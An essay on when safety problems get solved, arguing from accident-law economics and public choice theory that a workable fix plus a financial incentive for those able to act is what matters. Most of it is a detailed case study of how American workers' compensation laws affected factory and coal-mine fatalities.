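# When safety problems get solved: workable fixes and financial incentives for those who can act

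## The two conditions and the theory behind them

Industrial societies have brought some technological dangers under control within a generation and have lived with others for many decades. One explanation is that people solve a safety problem when two conditions hold: a workable fix exists, and those able to apply it gain financially by doing so. This explanation is simpler than accounts that credit the successes to rising wealth, better engineering, public anger or regulation. Most of the reasoning behind it comes from the economics of accident law. The rest comes from public choice theory, the study of politics that treats voters, officials and lobbies as pursuing their own interests. The explanation also bears on current policy, because legislators are deciding what frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, should owe for harm their systems cause.

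Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of technology, described in *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, an essay for The Roots of Progress, how injuries in American steel mills fell from 80.8 per million hours worked in 1907 to 9.7 in 1939. He gave much of the credit to laws that made employers pay for almost any injury at work, whoever was at fault. A reader commented that the case stood out because the problem was solvable and the people who could solve it had a direct financial incentive to do so. By contrast, the reader thought that two common responses to a social problem, raising awareness of it and appointing someone to deal with it, often made things worse. The reader granted that awareness did matter in the factories. In Crawford's account, reformers who publicised the deaths helped get the laws passed, and the laws led companies to set up safety departments.

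Safety problems are said to get solved when a workable fix exists and those who can act have a financial incentive, but this claim risks being circular if the two conditions are defined loosely. Someone who calls a problem solvable only after it has been solved, or who infers an incentive from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, will never find a counterexample. Both conditions need definitions that an observer could apply before learning the outcome. The claim would then be wrong if a hazard persisted even though both conditions were met, or disappeared even though one was missing.

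### What makes a problem solvable

A safety problem is solvable when engineers know a fix or could find one, when observers can measure what the fix does, and when the fix costs less than the harm it prevents. The first two parts of this definition come from a long argument about technology policy. In 1967, the American physicist Alvin Weinberg suggested that technical engineering could work better than social engineering. As Brookings' *Can We Design A Good Technical Fix?* summarizes the idea, quick fixes would at least relieve the most urgent problems while people worked out fuller solutions. It is hard to tell which problems a technical fix will solve. Pielke's *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix* gives spectacles as an example of an uncontroversial fix and nuclear power as an example of a deeply contested one.

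In 2008, Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University proposed a test in *Nature*, based on a contrast between vaccination and the teaching of reading. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* described the contrast when the *Nature* article appeared. Societies value both disease prevention and literacy, and researchers have studied both at length. Vaccination has made great progress, but no method of teaching children to read has won lasting or widespread acceptance, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that teaching had become more effective even over a century.

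Sarewitz and Nelson's first rule is that the technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect relationship connecting the problem to the solution. A vaccine acts on almost all the variables that matter for preventing the disease, so it works reliably even in a badly run health system. The results of a reading method, by contrast, vary with the setting, and Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, attributes the lack of agreement among reading researchers to this dependence on context. Sarewitz and Nelson expect improvement to be much harder where knowledge has to pass through training, incentives, organisations or public policy before it does any good.

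The second rule is that people must be able to assess the effects of the fix by relatively unambiguous and uncontroversial criteria. Agreement about the benefit allows doctors, parents, schools, insurers, manufacturers and regulators to coordinate without anyone directing them all. Not everyone has to agree. Vaccines have met moral and practical opposition since their earliest use, but it has not stopped their long-term advance, partly because their effectiveness is hard to dispute.

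The third rule is that research is most likely to solve a social problem when it improves an existing standardised technical core. Vaccination began more than two centuries ago with trial and error and folk wisdom, well before anyone understood immunity, so later researchers had something definite to improve. The rule helps define a fix that engineers "could find" as one that already works in a crude form. If a problem meets none of the three rules, Sarewitz and Nelson advise governments to describe their research as a search for fundamental knowledge that can succeed only in the long term and has a significant chance of failure.

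A guard over the moving gears of a factory machine does well on this test. It keeps hands out no matter who operates the machine, anyone can count the injuries before and after, and it improves a machine that already exists. Other applications are more debatable. Sarewitz and Nelson concluded that research on climate change should concentrate on removing carbon dioxide from the air rather than on low-emission energy, which Hill expected to provoke argument. One weakness of the test is that none of its three rules covers price. A machine that removes carbon dioxide from the air could satisfy all three and still cost more than the damage it prevents.

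Hence the third part of the definition. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, has worked out much of the theory it draws on. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calls a precaution cost-justified if it costs less than the expected reduction in harm that it brings about. The expected harm is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), Shavell illustrates the calculation with an accident that would cause a loss of 100:

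| Level of care | Cost of care | Probability of accident | Expected loss | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 |

Moving from no care to moderate care costs 3 and saves 5, but the next step costs another 3 and saves only 2. Moderate care is therefore best, although it leaves a 10% probability of an accident. In general, if *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident and *h* the harm, society does best at the level of care that minimises *x + p(x)h*. At that point, one more unit of spending reduces the expected harm by one unit.

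Solving a safety problem therefore means reducing the hazard until more care would cost more than it saved, which seldom means eliminating it. Where people place that point depends heavily on the value they assign to *h*. If they put a low value on a life, or on an injury that appears decades after exposure, a hazard can look too expensive to fix when it is not.

### Who bears the harm and who can prevent it

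A fix that is worth its cost to society may be worth nothing to the party who would have to pay for it. Economists call a cost that an activity imposes on people not involved in it an externality. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) begins with the standard example, a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. The owner counts wages and coal as costs, but not the harm from the smoke. Before Coase, most economists had followed the British economist A. C. Pigou in concluding that the law should make the owner liable for the damage.

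Ronald Coase objected that harm of this kind is reciprocal. Protecting the neighbours means restricting the factory, which harms its owner, so the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. The Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes* (2023) applies the point to a town where a paper mill, a water treatment plant, kayakers and anglers all use the same river.

Other economists turned a result from Coase's article into a theorem. As Medema (2020) states it, rational parties who can bargain without cost will allocate resources efficiently, whoever holds the legal rights at the start. Suppose that a factory's smoke does 100 of damage to its neighbours and a filter costs 40. If the owner is liable for the damage, the owner fits the filter. If not, the neighbours can offer between 40 and 100 and the owner will still fit it, so the law determines only who pays.

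Few real hazards meet the condition. A thousand neighbours would have to find one another, agree on how much each should pay, and deal with those who hoped the rest would pay for them. People who will be hurt in a future accident do not yet know that they will be. *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* argues that economists took up the early, theoretical pages of Coase's article and neglected the later ones, where his legal cases make sense only in a world full of such transaction costs. In that world, it matters a great deal who the law says must bear the loss.

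Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar at Yale, proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the loss should fall on the party that can prevent it most cheaply, now usually called the least-cost avoider. In Shavell's illustration, injurers can prevent a loss of 100 by spending 10, and victims can prevent it by spending 20. Precautions by both would waste money, so only the injurers should act, and a rule that makes them pay for the loss will lead them to do so.

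Shavell also warns that the cheapest-avoider idea fits only cases in which either party, acting alone, can remove the risk. More often, both can reduce it. In another of his examples, where the possible loss is again 100, the total cost to society is 15 if nobody takes care, 14 if only the victim does, 13 if only the injurer does and 11 if both do. Making only the cheapest avoider take care would leave the total at 13. A rule that compensates victims in full, whatever they did, has the same defect, because it removes their reason to be careful. Taking less care because someone else will bear the loss is known as moral hazard.

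### The decision rule

The second condition, an aligned incentive, holds when the party able to reduce a hazard gains more by reducing it than by leaving it. For a party moved only by money, this comes down to one inequality. Let *c* be the cost of a precaution, *p₀* the probability of an accident without it, *p₁* the probability with it, and *D* the damages that the party would have to pay. The party takes the precaution when

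*c < (p₀ − p₁) × D*.

Society's test is the same, except that the full harm *h* replaces the damages *D*. Private and public interests coincide when damages equal the harm, but when damages are lower, some precautions would benefit society and no profit-seeking firm will buy them.

Suppose a safety device costs a firm $100 a year and prevents one death every ten years. If each death costs the firm $200, the device saves it an average of $20 a year, so the firm does not buy it. If each death costs $2,000, the device saves $200 a year, so the firm buys it. The break-even point is $1,000 per death. The $200 and $2,000 figures come from Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, which estimates that a worker's death cost an American railway perhaps $200 before a 1908 federal liability law and $2,000 after it. A hazard can therefore persist for years despite a workable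 fix, then disappear without any advance in engineering once deaths cost the firm more.

*D* stands for what the party pays on average, which can be far less than the award in a successful lawsuit. A $2,000 award that one family in ten collects costs the firm the same on average as paying every family $200. Delay, legal defences and the difficulty of proving who caused an injury all reduce *D*.

Two kinds of law set the figure. Under negligence liability, the injured party is paid only if it shows that the other party was careless. Under no-fault liability, which economists usually call strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Judge Learned Hand's well-known 1947 statement of the American negligence standard has the same form as the decision rule. He wrote that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability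 *P* of the loss multiplied by the size *L* of the loss. Shavell shows that when courts set the standard correctly, both kinds of liability lead injurers to take the right amount of care. In the table above, a firm under no-fault liability faces total costs of 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care, so it picks moderate care. Under negligence, the costs are 15, 3 and 6, so it again picks moderate care.

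The equivalence does not extend to how much of a risky activity people undertake. Suppose each round of an activity requires care costing 3 and still leaves an expected loss of 10 to others. The first round is worth 40 to the person doing it, the second 20 and the third 9. Society is better off without the third round, which brings 9 and costs 13. Under no-fault liability, the person bears the full 13 for each round and stops after two. Under negligence liability, a person who takes care owes nothing for accidents, pays only the 3, and goes on to the third round. The difference matters most for activities that remain dangerous however carefully people do them.

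A negligence standard is also limited to the aspects of care on which a court can gather evidence, so a firm has little reason to attend to the others. Shavell gives research on safer designs as an important case. To find a firm negligent for not having looked for a safer product, a court would have to reconstruct what the research would have cost at the time and how likely it was to succeed. A firm that expects the court never to learn of an opportunity may choose not to pursue it. That may even be wise, since starting the investigation could create the evidence that the opportunity existed.

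The two conditions are not independent. Some fixes exist only because somebody had a reason to look for them. A firm that pays for every injury profits from any way of preventing injuries, including ways nobody has invented yet, so it will fund the search for them. A historian who finds no workable fix in the years before a change in the law therefore cannot safely conclude that the problem was unsolvable then, since nobody may have been looking. But an incentive cannot produce a fix that is beyond current science. Sarewitz and Nelson's third rule is most useful here: money speeds up the improvement of something that already partly works.

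Customers, as well as liability, can give firms an incentive to make safer products. In Shavell's analysis of firms and their customers, buyers who know how dangerous each product is count the risk as part of its price, so a careless manufacturer loses business even without the threat of a lawsuit. If buyers cannot tell which firms' products are safer, they do not reward a firm for spending more on safety. Market pressure also gives firms no incentive to protect bystanders, because bystanders are not customers.

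### When the party at fault cannot pay

The decision rule assumes that the party can pay *D*. A party that could not pay the full damages for the harm it might cause is judgment-proof, and the threat of those damages does not fully deter it. Shavell (1986) gives the simplest case in *The Judgment Proof Problem*: someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability, because others bear the remaining $70,000.

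Suppose an accident would do harm of 1,000, the firm responsible is worth 100, and care costing 3 would cut the probability of the accident from 2% to 1%. Care would reduce the expected harm from 20 to 10, so society would benefit from it. But the firm can't lose more than the 100 it has, so care would reduce its expected payment only from 2 to 1. That is less than the 3 it would spend, so it does nothing. Under no-fault liability, the firm would have to be worth more than 300 for the precaution to save it money.

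Negligence liability does somewhat better here. A firm that takes proper care escapes liability under a negligence rule, whereas under a no-fault rule care only makes liability less likely. With the same numbers, a careless firm worth 200 faces an expected payment of 4 under negligence and can avoid all of it by spending 3 on care, so it takes care. Under no-fault liability, spending the 3 would save it only 2. The negligence rule gives the firm enough reason to take care once it is worth 150, compared with 300 under no-fault liability. Shavell proves that this advantage holds generally. The case for no-fault rules is therefore weaker when firms are poor relative to the harm, although those rules better control how much dangerous activity goes on.

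The shortfall is worst for precautions against extreme accidents. If a measure leaves the probability of an accident at 2% but halves the harm from 1,000 to 500, society again gains 10. The firm gains nothing, because it would lose its entire 100 in either case. Shavell's example is an extra concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which would matter only in a catastrophe whose harm far exceeded the owner's net worth. The same reasoning would apply to a catastrophe caused by an AI system. Even a large firm can therefore have too little incentive to take precautions if its assets are small relative to the harm it could do.

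Insurance could remedy this, but a judgment-proof party has little reason to buy it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A government can make cover compulsory, and a firm whose premium equals the harm it is expected to do will then take that harm into account when deciding whether to engage in the activity at all. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to strengthen the incentive to reduce risk if insurers can observe the level of care, and to weaken it if they cannot.

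The second outcome is moral hazard again, and compulsory insurance can be worse than no insurance. In Shavell's earlier paper, an electricity company worth $200 million has to carry $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the company trains its operators, better training does not lower the premium, so the company may not bother with it. Without the policy, the company would have had its own $200 million at risk. Insurers can check whether a safety device is in place much more easily than they can check how staff behave each day. Some insurers instead use experience rating, setting the premium by the insured party's own record of losses.

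Shavell considers several other remedies and finds each imperfect. A minimum level of assets for anyone entering the business removes the worst cases, but it also shuts out firms that could have paid for the expected harm. A chemical plant, for example, might be able to cause several million dollars in losses, but its expected harm might be only about $100,000 because accidents are rare. Courts can extend liability to a parent company or another party with money and some control over the injurer. Regulators can order specific precautions, but only insofar as they know which ones to order. The threat of prison deters people who are not afraid of bankruptcy, but it places a considerable burden on society.

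### Who gains from the law

This analysis takes the law as given. But someone has to enact the rule that raises *D*, and a firm can have a financial reason to fix a hazard under such a rule without having one to support the rule itself.

The device that costs $100 a year shows the difference. When a death costs the firm $200, it goes without the device and pays an average of $20 a year. Once the new law raises the cost of a death to $2,000, the firm buys the device and spends $100 a year. The purchase is in its interest under the law, but the law has raised its costs by $80 a year, so on these figures the firm should have lobbied against it. The same motive can therefore lead an industry to resist a safety law for years and then comply promptly once it passes.

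If a safety law would hurt the firms that can fix a hazard, other people have to want the law enough to get it passed. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson explained why they often fail. Suppose a law would spare each of a million people $10 of harm a year and cost each of five firms $1 million a year. The public would gain $10 million a year, twice what the firms would lose. Each firm has good reason to hire lobbyists, but no citizen has good reason to spend a day campaigning for $10, especially since the law would also protect those who did nothing. Political scientists call this a contest between concentrated interests (large stakes held by a few who organise easily) and diffuse interests (small stakes spread over many people who seldom organise).

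Olson allowed that a large group can organise if it offers its members something outsiders cannot have, as a union does when it controls who may work in a trade. But the theory alone does not easily explain the campaigns that people join out of conviction.

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, took the argument further in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries seek regulation because the state can do things for them that they cannot do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors or hampering substitutes. He cited Texas and Louisiana, which in the 1930s limited trucks that competed with the railways to half the load allowed for other trucks. On this view, a safety rule deserves suspicion if established firms welcome it. They may be able to meet its fixed costs when smaller rivals cannot, so the rule may protect them more than it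 protects the public.

Stigler's theory explains licensing and price controls better than it explains laws that passed despite an industry's opposition. James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, accounted for both in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by asking who gains from a measure, who loses from it, and whether each group is concentrated or diffuse.

| Who gains | Who pays | Wilson's term | Example |
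|---|---|---|---|
| Many people, a little each | Many people, a little each | Majoritarian politics | Old-age pensions under Social Security |
| A few, a great deal each | Many people, a little each | Client politics | Licences that limit entry to a trade |
| Many people, a little each | A few, a great deal each | Entrepreneurial politics | American car safety law of 1966 |
| A few, a great deal each | A few, a great deal each | Interest-group politics | Labour law, with unions facing employers |

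Stigler's cases belong to client politics, where the public hardly notices what it is paying. A law that makes the producers of a hazard pay for harm to scattered strangers usually falls under entrepreneurial politics, and Olson's premises imply that such laws should almost never pass. Wilson's explanation was that someone such as a campaigner, a journalist or an ambitious legislator can act for people who will not organise themselves, generally with the help of a scandal or a disaster. Ralph Nader did this for the car safety law. The timing of such laws is therefore irregular and depends more on events and personalities than on when the fix became available.

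A safety law is also easier to pass if it offers firms something besides safety, as the American laws on compensation for injured workers did. According to Aldrich, these laws appealed to businesses because they made the cost of accidents more predictable and reduced labour strife, while unions and reformers expected larger and more certain payments. Both sides were organised and expected to gain, so the laws did not need a campaigner like Nader to get them passed.

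Enforcement also depends on politics. The public attention that gets an entrepreneurial law passed soon shifts to other issues, while the firms that pay for the law keep dealing with the agency that administers it. If they persuade the agency to ask less of them, they will expect to pay less in damages or fines, regardless of the penalties in the statute, and fewer precautions will be worth buying.

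## Workers' compensation in American factories and coal mines

Between 1911 and 1921, most American states replaced negligence liability for injuries at work with workers' compensation, a form of no-fault liability. The change comes close to an experiment on the theory because it sharply raised what employers paid for accidents and took effect at different dates in different states. It covered both factories, where many precautions were cheap, and coal mines, where some of the most important ones were expensive. After the laws passed, deaths from machinery appear to have fallen, while deaths in coal mines appear to have risen.

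### Accidents under negligence liability

Under the older rule, an employer had to take due care, which meant hiring competent workers, enforcing sensible rules, providing safe premises and equipment, and warning of dangers. An injured worker had to prove that the employer had failed in this duty and that the failure had caused the accident. A worker who proved both could in principle recover lost wages, medical costs and something for pain and suffering.

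Even then, the employer had three defences. Under assumption of risk, the employer owed nothing if the danger was ordinary for the job, or if the worker had known about and accepted it. A steeplejack who fell would probably have received nothing. The fellow-servant rule freed the employer from liability if a coworker had caused the accident, for instance by propping a mine roof badly. Under contributory negligence, workers lost their claim if their own carelessness had contributed to the accident.

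Some legal scholars have since defended these rules as efficient. William Landes and Richard Posner argued that contributory negligence made workers careful, that the fellow-servant rule gave them a reason to report dangerous colleagues, and that workers who knew the risks of a job could bargain for higher pay. The economists Fishback and Kantor (2000) replied in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* that going to court cost so much that the system in practice could differ greatly from the rules on paper. A final decision could take up to four years, and witnesses often worked for the defendant and feared losing their jobs. In a Minnesota survey of 1909–10, the parties settled 89% of fatal cases out of court.

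Several states investigated what the families of workers killed in accidents received, and Fishback and Kantor pooled surveys from New York, Pennsylvania, Virginia, Minnesota and Illinois. More than four in ten families received nothing from the employer, with the share ranging from 22% in Minnesota to 61% in Illinois. Including families that received nothing, the average payment was about 56% of one year's earnings, while the lost wages were worth ten to twenty years' earnings. On average, employers therefore paid three to six cents for each dollar of wages a family lost. In one Pennsylvania sample, two-thirds of the families spent more because of the accident than they received from the employer.

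These figures do not show that the courts ignored the law, because even a perfectly run negligence system would have left many families with nothing. Investigators blamed the employer for between 0.2% and 48% of accidents, depending on the survey. But such a system would have paid the remaining families many years' earnings, and in three of the four samples that recorded individual payments, fewer than 1% of families received more than four years' earnings. A factory owner deciding whether to buy a machine guard therefore faced damages (*D* in the decision rule) that were very small compared with the harm.

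### What no-fault compensation cost employers

Workers' compensation made the employer liable for almost any injury that arose from work, except when workers were drunk or had hurt themselves on purpose. Payments followed a fixed schedule, and workers gave up the right to sue. Under New Jersey's 1911 law, which many other states used as a model, the widow and two children of a man killed at work who had earned the average wage of $14.83 a week would receive $6.67 a week for nearly six years. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor 2000) values these payments at $1,840, about two and a half times the man's annual income. Georgia's first law provided about two years' income, while New York and Oregon provided more than five.

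Surveys in 1915 found that only 2.9% of dead workers' families in Ohio and 9.4% in Connecticut received nothing under the new laws, often because the death had not happened at work or fell under one of the exceptions. For injuries of all kinds, payments as a share of wages rose by 75% to 200%. Wisconsin employers paid out about 25 cents per $100 of wages in 1906, and injured workers there received 82 cents in 1913 under the new law. At the Stonega Coke and Coal Company in Virginia, a state with low benefits, the figure rose from $0.97 in 1916–18 to $1.70 in 1919–23. Employers who bought insurance probably paid about two-thirds more than the expected benefits, because the premium also covered the insurer's expenses.

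Accident costs multiplied but remained a small part of the wage bill. Crawford argues in his essay for The Roots of Progress that the form of the payment mattered as well as its size. Under negligence liability, a company could save money by fighting a claim, but once it had to pay regardless of fault, the obvious way to save was to reduce injuries.

The payments, at two and a half years' income, still covered only an eighth to a quarter of the ten to twenty years' income that a family lost. Firms therefore still had no financial reason to buy some precautions whose benefits to society would have exceeded their cost. Most states also exempted firms with fewer than five workers, and many left out farming and domestic service.

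### Why employers supported the laws

Many employers campaigned for workers' compensation even though it multiplied their accident costs, which by the decision rule alone should have led them to oppose it. The National Association of Manufacturers endorsed it in 1911. The National Civic Federation, which brought together leaders of large corporations and conservative unions, had spent much of its time between 1908 and 1910 developing and promoting a bill.

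*The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) attributes this support to changes in the old system. In 1900, seven states had laws restricting at least one of the three defences for accidents outside the railways, and by 1911, 23 did. Over the same period, workplace accident cases reaching state supreme courts rose from 154 to 490, and total inflation-adjusted premiums for accident and employers' liability insurance grew to about three and a half times their earlier level.

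In Washington State, rulings in 1902 and 1905 largely destroyed employers' assumption-of-risk defence. By 1910, insurers were charging even a new factory with every safety device installed $1.50 per $100 of payroll, up from $0.45. Employers facing such increases found a fixed schedule of payments attractive, even though it cost more on average than negligence liability had.

Workers and insurers also had reasons to support the laws. Unions had spent years trying to abolish the three defences, but many injured workers still received nothing, and much of what employers spent went to insurers and lawyers. In 1909 the American Federation of Labor, the main national union body, switched to supporting workers' compensation. Insurers expected to sell policies covering employers' entire workforces. Their premiums from workers' compensation rose from nothing in 1911 to $114 million in 1920, while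 Fishback and Kantor estimate that the laws reduced their liability business by only $41.5 million. Insurers objected mainly when a state proposed to sell the insurance itself.

Coase's reasoning would suggest that, with so many people standing to gain, employers and workers might have made the same bargain privately. Employers tried to, but it took legislation to make the exchange binding. Courts generally refused to enforce contracts, signed before an accident, in which workers gave up the right to sue, and 28 states wrote that refusal into statute. Firms could offer benefits after an accident in exchange for a promise not to sue, but a worker with a strong case could turn the money down and go to court. Such a scheme therefore added to the employer's costs without removing the risk of a large award.

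The dates of the laws fit this account. Fishback and Kantor used data on each state from 1909 onwards to estimate what made a state more likely to adopt workers' compensation. A law restricting employers' defences raised the chance of adoption in a given year by 7.9 percentage points. Higher insurance premiums and more supreme court cases also brought adoption forward, and union strength had the largest relative effect. States with large and productive manufacturers acted earlier too, perhaps because those firms expected the law to raise their smaller rivals' costs by more than their own, a motive consistent with Stigler's theory of regulation.

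The evidence on public concern is less clear. States with more dangerous industries did not act sooner, so Fishback and Kantor infer that awareness of accidents mattered much less than the change in liability. But they measured the danger of each state's mix of industries, which may have had little to do with how much voters knew or cared. States that gave more votes to Theodore Roosevelt's reform campaign in 1912 tended to act earlier, even after allowing for the other influences. The reformers' publicity may therefore have helped, as Crawford believes, even if employers' own costs had more influence on when states acted.

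Employers and labour leaders who agreed on the principle of workers' compensation could still disagree on the details. Kantor and Fishback, in *How Minnesota Adopted Workers' Compensation*, describe a meeting in January 1909 at which the heads of the state employers' association, the labour federation's secretary and a representative of the bar agreed to work for a law together. All three then joined the commission drafting it, but soon split. The employers' representative wanted firms to be free to stay out, workers to pay a fifth of the insurance cost, and a cap of $50,000 on an employer's liability for any one accident. The labour federation thought even its own secretary's bill was not generous enough and refused to back it. Minnesota did not pass a law until 1913, and its benefits ranked nineteenth among the 22 states that had laws by then. By 1921, it ranked tenth out of 42.

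According to *The Political Economy of Workers' Compensation Benefit Levels, 1910-1930* (1998), employers in dangerous industries across the country limited benefits, while unions and the commissions that ran the systems helped raise them. Employers therefore probably had less incentive to prevent accidents where dangerous industries had more political power.

### Who paid, and whether the harm was an externality

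Employers also expected to recover part of the cost of workers' compensation by paying lower wages. Fishback and Kantor compared hourly pay across states and years in coal mining, lumber and the unionised building trades, allowing for changes in product prices, skill and general economic conditions. For each extra cent of expected accident benefits, hourly earnings fell by about 1.7 cents for coal miners and about one cent for lumber workers. Insuring each extra cent of benefits cost employers about 1.67 cents, so coal operators seem to have passed the whole cost on to miners. Wages in the building trades did not fall measurably.

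Unions probably explain much of the difference. In coal mining, the estimated fall was 2.7 cents in districts with no union members and 0.4 cents in fully unionised ones, although the gap disappears under a different statistical specification. About 90% of American workers did not belong to a union, so if these industries were typical, most workers paid for a good part of their own compensation.

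Workers may still have gained from the exchange, because accident insurance had been hard to buy. The insurer Aetna sold doctors up to $10,000 of cover against accidental death but limited some coal miners to $250. Many families saved against the risk instead. Using a survey of about 7,500 working-class households, Fishback and Kantor found that households with an extra $7.15 in expected accident benefits saved $8 to $12 less. They conclude that families had been saving for accidents because they could not get enough insurance.

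Employers still had a financial reason to prevent accidents even when wages fell because of the law. A mill that paid 2% lower wages kept that saving whether it had ten accidents in a year or none. Each accident it prevented also saved it a compensation payment, or reduced its premium if its insurer took its accident record into account.

The wage evidence is also relevant to an objection to calling these injuries an externality. A steelworker agreed to the contract that exposed him to danger and could in principle demand extra pay in return. If he got it, his employer was already paying for the risk before the law changed.

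To some extent, employers paid for danger through higher wages. Fishback and Kantor report that in Kansas in the 1880s, men in more dangerous industries earned enough extra to cover 63% of the additional income they could expect to lose through accidents. The figure was 38% in Maine and 220% in California. Work inside a coal mine paid about 14% more than work of similar skill outside it. Railwaymen's pay between 1892 and 1909 implied a value for a life roughly equal to a worker's lifetime earnings. But there was no sign of extra pay for danger among women in Indianapolis or children in New Jersey, perhaps because their risks were lower and varied less.

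The objection is partly right, because employers already bore some of the cost of accidents through higher wages for dangerous work. But extra pay for a dangerous trade gives an individual firm little reason to make its own workplace safer. These studies compared industries and occupations rather than individual firms. A mill owner who bought safety guards still had to pay the same wages as everyone else, unless workers could tell that his mill was safer and would accept less pay to work there. Accidents also harmed workers' wives and children, who had no part in the wage agreement. Workers' compensation made a firm's costs depend on how many accidents it had, which gave the firm a financial reason to prevent them.

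### What firms did about accidents

Large firms responded by setting up safety departments under engineers and joint committees of workers and managers. In 1913 companies founded the National Safety Council to share what they learned. Crawford's essay for The Roots of Progress, which draws mainly on Aldrich's book *Safety First*, describes how engineers enclosed moving parts and fitted locks so that a machine would not start unless its guard was in place. They redesigned levers so that an accidental knock would switch a machine off. They also added reversing gears, so that workers no longer had to clear jams by hand. Ford's engineers sent their improved designs to toolmakers, and in time guards became standard equipment on new machines.

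Most of these devices meet the tests for a solvable problem, as simple guards do. Crawford's account suggests that the devices appeared once companies started paying people to look for them.

Changing how people worked was harder. One steel company found that employees in their first thirty days had accidents at twelve times the company's average rate, so firms put more effort into training new workers. Firms taught safe ways to lift loads, place ladders and sharpen knives, and ran poster campaigns and safety contests. Many workers resisted at first because they saw the rules as interference, and some thought caution was unmanly. In the last two decades of the nineteenth century, only eleven of more than 50,000 recorded strikes in the building and coal trades were directly about safety, and coal miners went on strike at least six times against safety measures.

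Insurers also pressed employers to improve safety. They paid for the accidents and saw more of them than all but the largest manufacturers did. Some specialised in particular industries, worked out which practices were safest and sent inspectors to check that clients followed them.

Government inspection had achieved much less. States typically had fewer than one inspector for every thousand workshops, and juries often acquitted manufacturers. Aldrich also found that it was almost impossible for legislators to write rules specific enough to enforce yet flexible enough to suit different industries, and new technology soon made many rules obsolete. Compensation laws did not require legislators to know which precautions were best.

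Injury rates fell a long way in the following decades. Crawford gives these figures from Aldrich's book for injuries per million hours worked:

| Industry or company | Reduction | Earliest rate (year) | Latest rate (year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | 96% | 43.2 (1912) | 1.9 (1937) |
| Portland cement | 96% | 97.0 (1909) | 4.3 (1939) |
| Steel | 88% | 80.8 (1907) | 9.7 (1939) |
| Paper and pulp | 67% | 46.3 (1920) | 15.2 (1939) |

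Compensation laws cannot explain all of this fall in injuries. Aldrich's overview of the period gives steel's average injury rate as 44.1 for 1910–13 and 11.7 for 1937–39, with deaths falling from 0.40 to 0.13 per million hours. If the two sets of figures are comparable, steel's injury rate had already fallen by nearly half before most of the laws could have had much effect. Pennsylvania, home to the Allegheny County mills, did not pass its law until 1915. Some large companies, including US Steel and DuPont, had started safety programmes before the new laws. These companies were highly visible and had much to lose from bad publicity, and liability costs were rising anyway.

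Other changes made work safer too. Fewer workers left their jobs each year, so factories had fewer beginners. Hours became shorter, and electric motors did away with the belts and shafts that had caught people's arms and clothing. After controlling for turnover and hours, Aldrich estimated that safety technology and practices reduced injury rates by 3.7% a year between 1926 and 1945, or about half over the whole period. The actual injury rate in manufacturing fell only from 24.2 to 18.6. If the estimate is right, safety work was offsetting pressures that raised injury rates, such as the rush of new workers into factories during the Second World War. But the estimate begins after nearly all the states had passed workers' compensation laws, so it doesn't show how much of the safety work those laws caused.

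### Deaths from machinery and deaths in coal mines

Because states adopted workers' compensation in different years, researchers can compare accident rates in states with and without it. They have focused mostly on deaths, since the laws led people to report many more minor injuries. Fishback and Kantor review the main studies.

James Chelius (1976) used death certificates from 26 states between 1900 and 1940 to count deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles, 87% of which occurred in workplaces. He divided each state's count by its labour force, then compared the result with the national rate to remove national trends. He also controlled for state safety regulation. Death rates fell under workers' compensation laws and under the earlier laws that restricted employers' defences.

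David Buffum (1992) reanalysed the same data with more control variables, including the shares of workers in large firms and in unions. He got Chelius's result with Chelius's method, but other specifications gave a smaller reduction, and he could not rule out that compensation laws had no effect. The measure is also rough, because the size of a state's labour force is a poor guide to how many hours people spent near dangerous machines, and those hours changed at different rates in different states. Buffum also found that accident rates on the railways fell after a federal law limited two of the railway employers' defences. Together, the studies make it likely that higher liability reduced deaths where employers controlled the machinery, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

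In coal mining, the result was the opposite. Fishback assembled data on the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930 and controlled for state mining regulations, coal prices, the use of cutting machines, strikes and the number of days mines were open. Fatality rates were about 28% higher under workers' compensation laws and 20% higher under laws restricting employers' defences. The 20% increase meant one more death a year for every 965 men. Buffum found increases of 19% and 25% in a sample he assembled independently. In an earlier version of his study, Fishback found an increase of 20% to 23% in states with public insurance funds and no statistically significant effect elsewhere, so 28% is at the high end of the estimates.

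Fishback and Kantor suggest an explanation based on how miners worked. Coal loaders and pick miners were paid by the ton, and each worked in a separate underground room where the roof could fall. Setting a prop to hold up the roof took time away from loading coal. Under negligence liability, a miner who put off setting the prop and was then hurt would probably receive little or nothing, because the employer could plead contributory negligence. Under workers' compensation, he would receive part of his wages, so he could put off the prop to load more coal and earn more, while bearing less of the loss if the roof fell, which is a clear case of moral hazard.

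Compensation could plausibly lead miners to take more risks, because most of those who were hurt lived to collect it. Only one accident in every fifty to a hundred killed the miner. Most roof falls caused bruises or broken limbs, so a man who skipped setting a roof prop was mainly weighing extra pay against the chance of an injury. Employers understood that compensation could encourage such risks, and had fought to cap benefits at two-thirds of wages for that reason.

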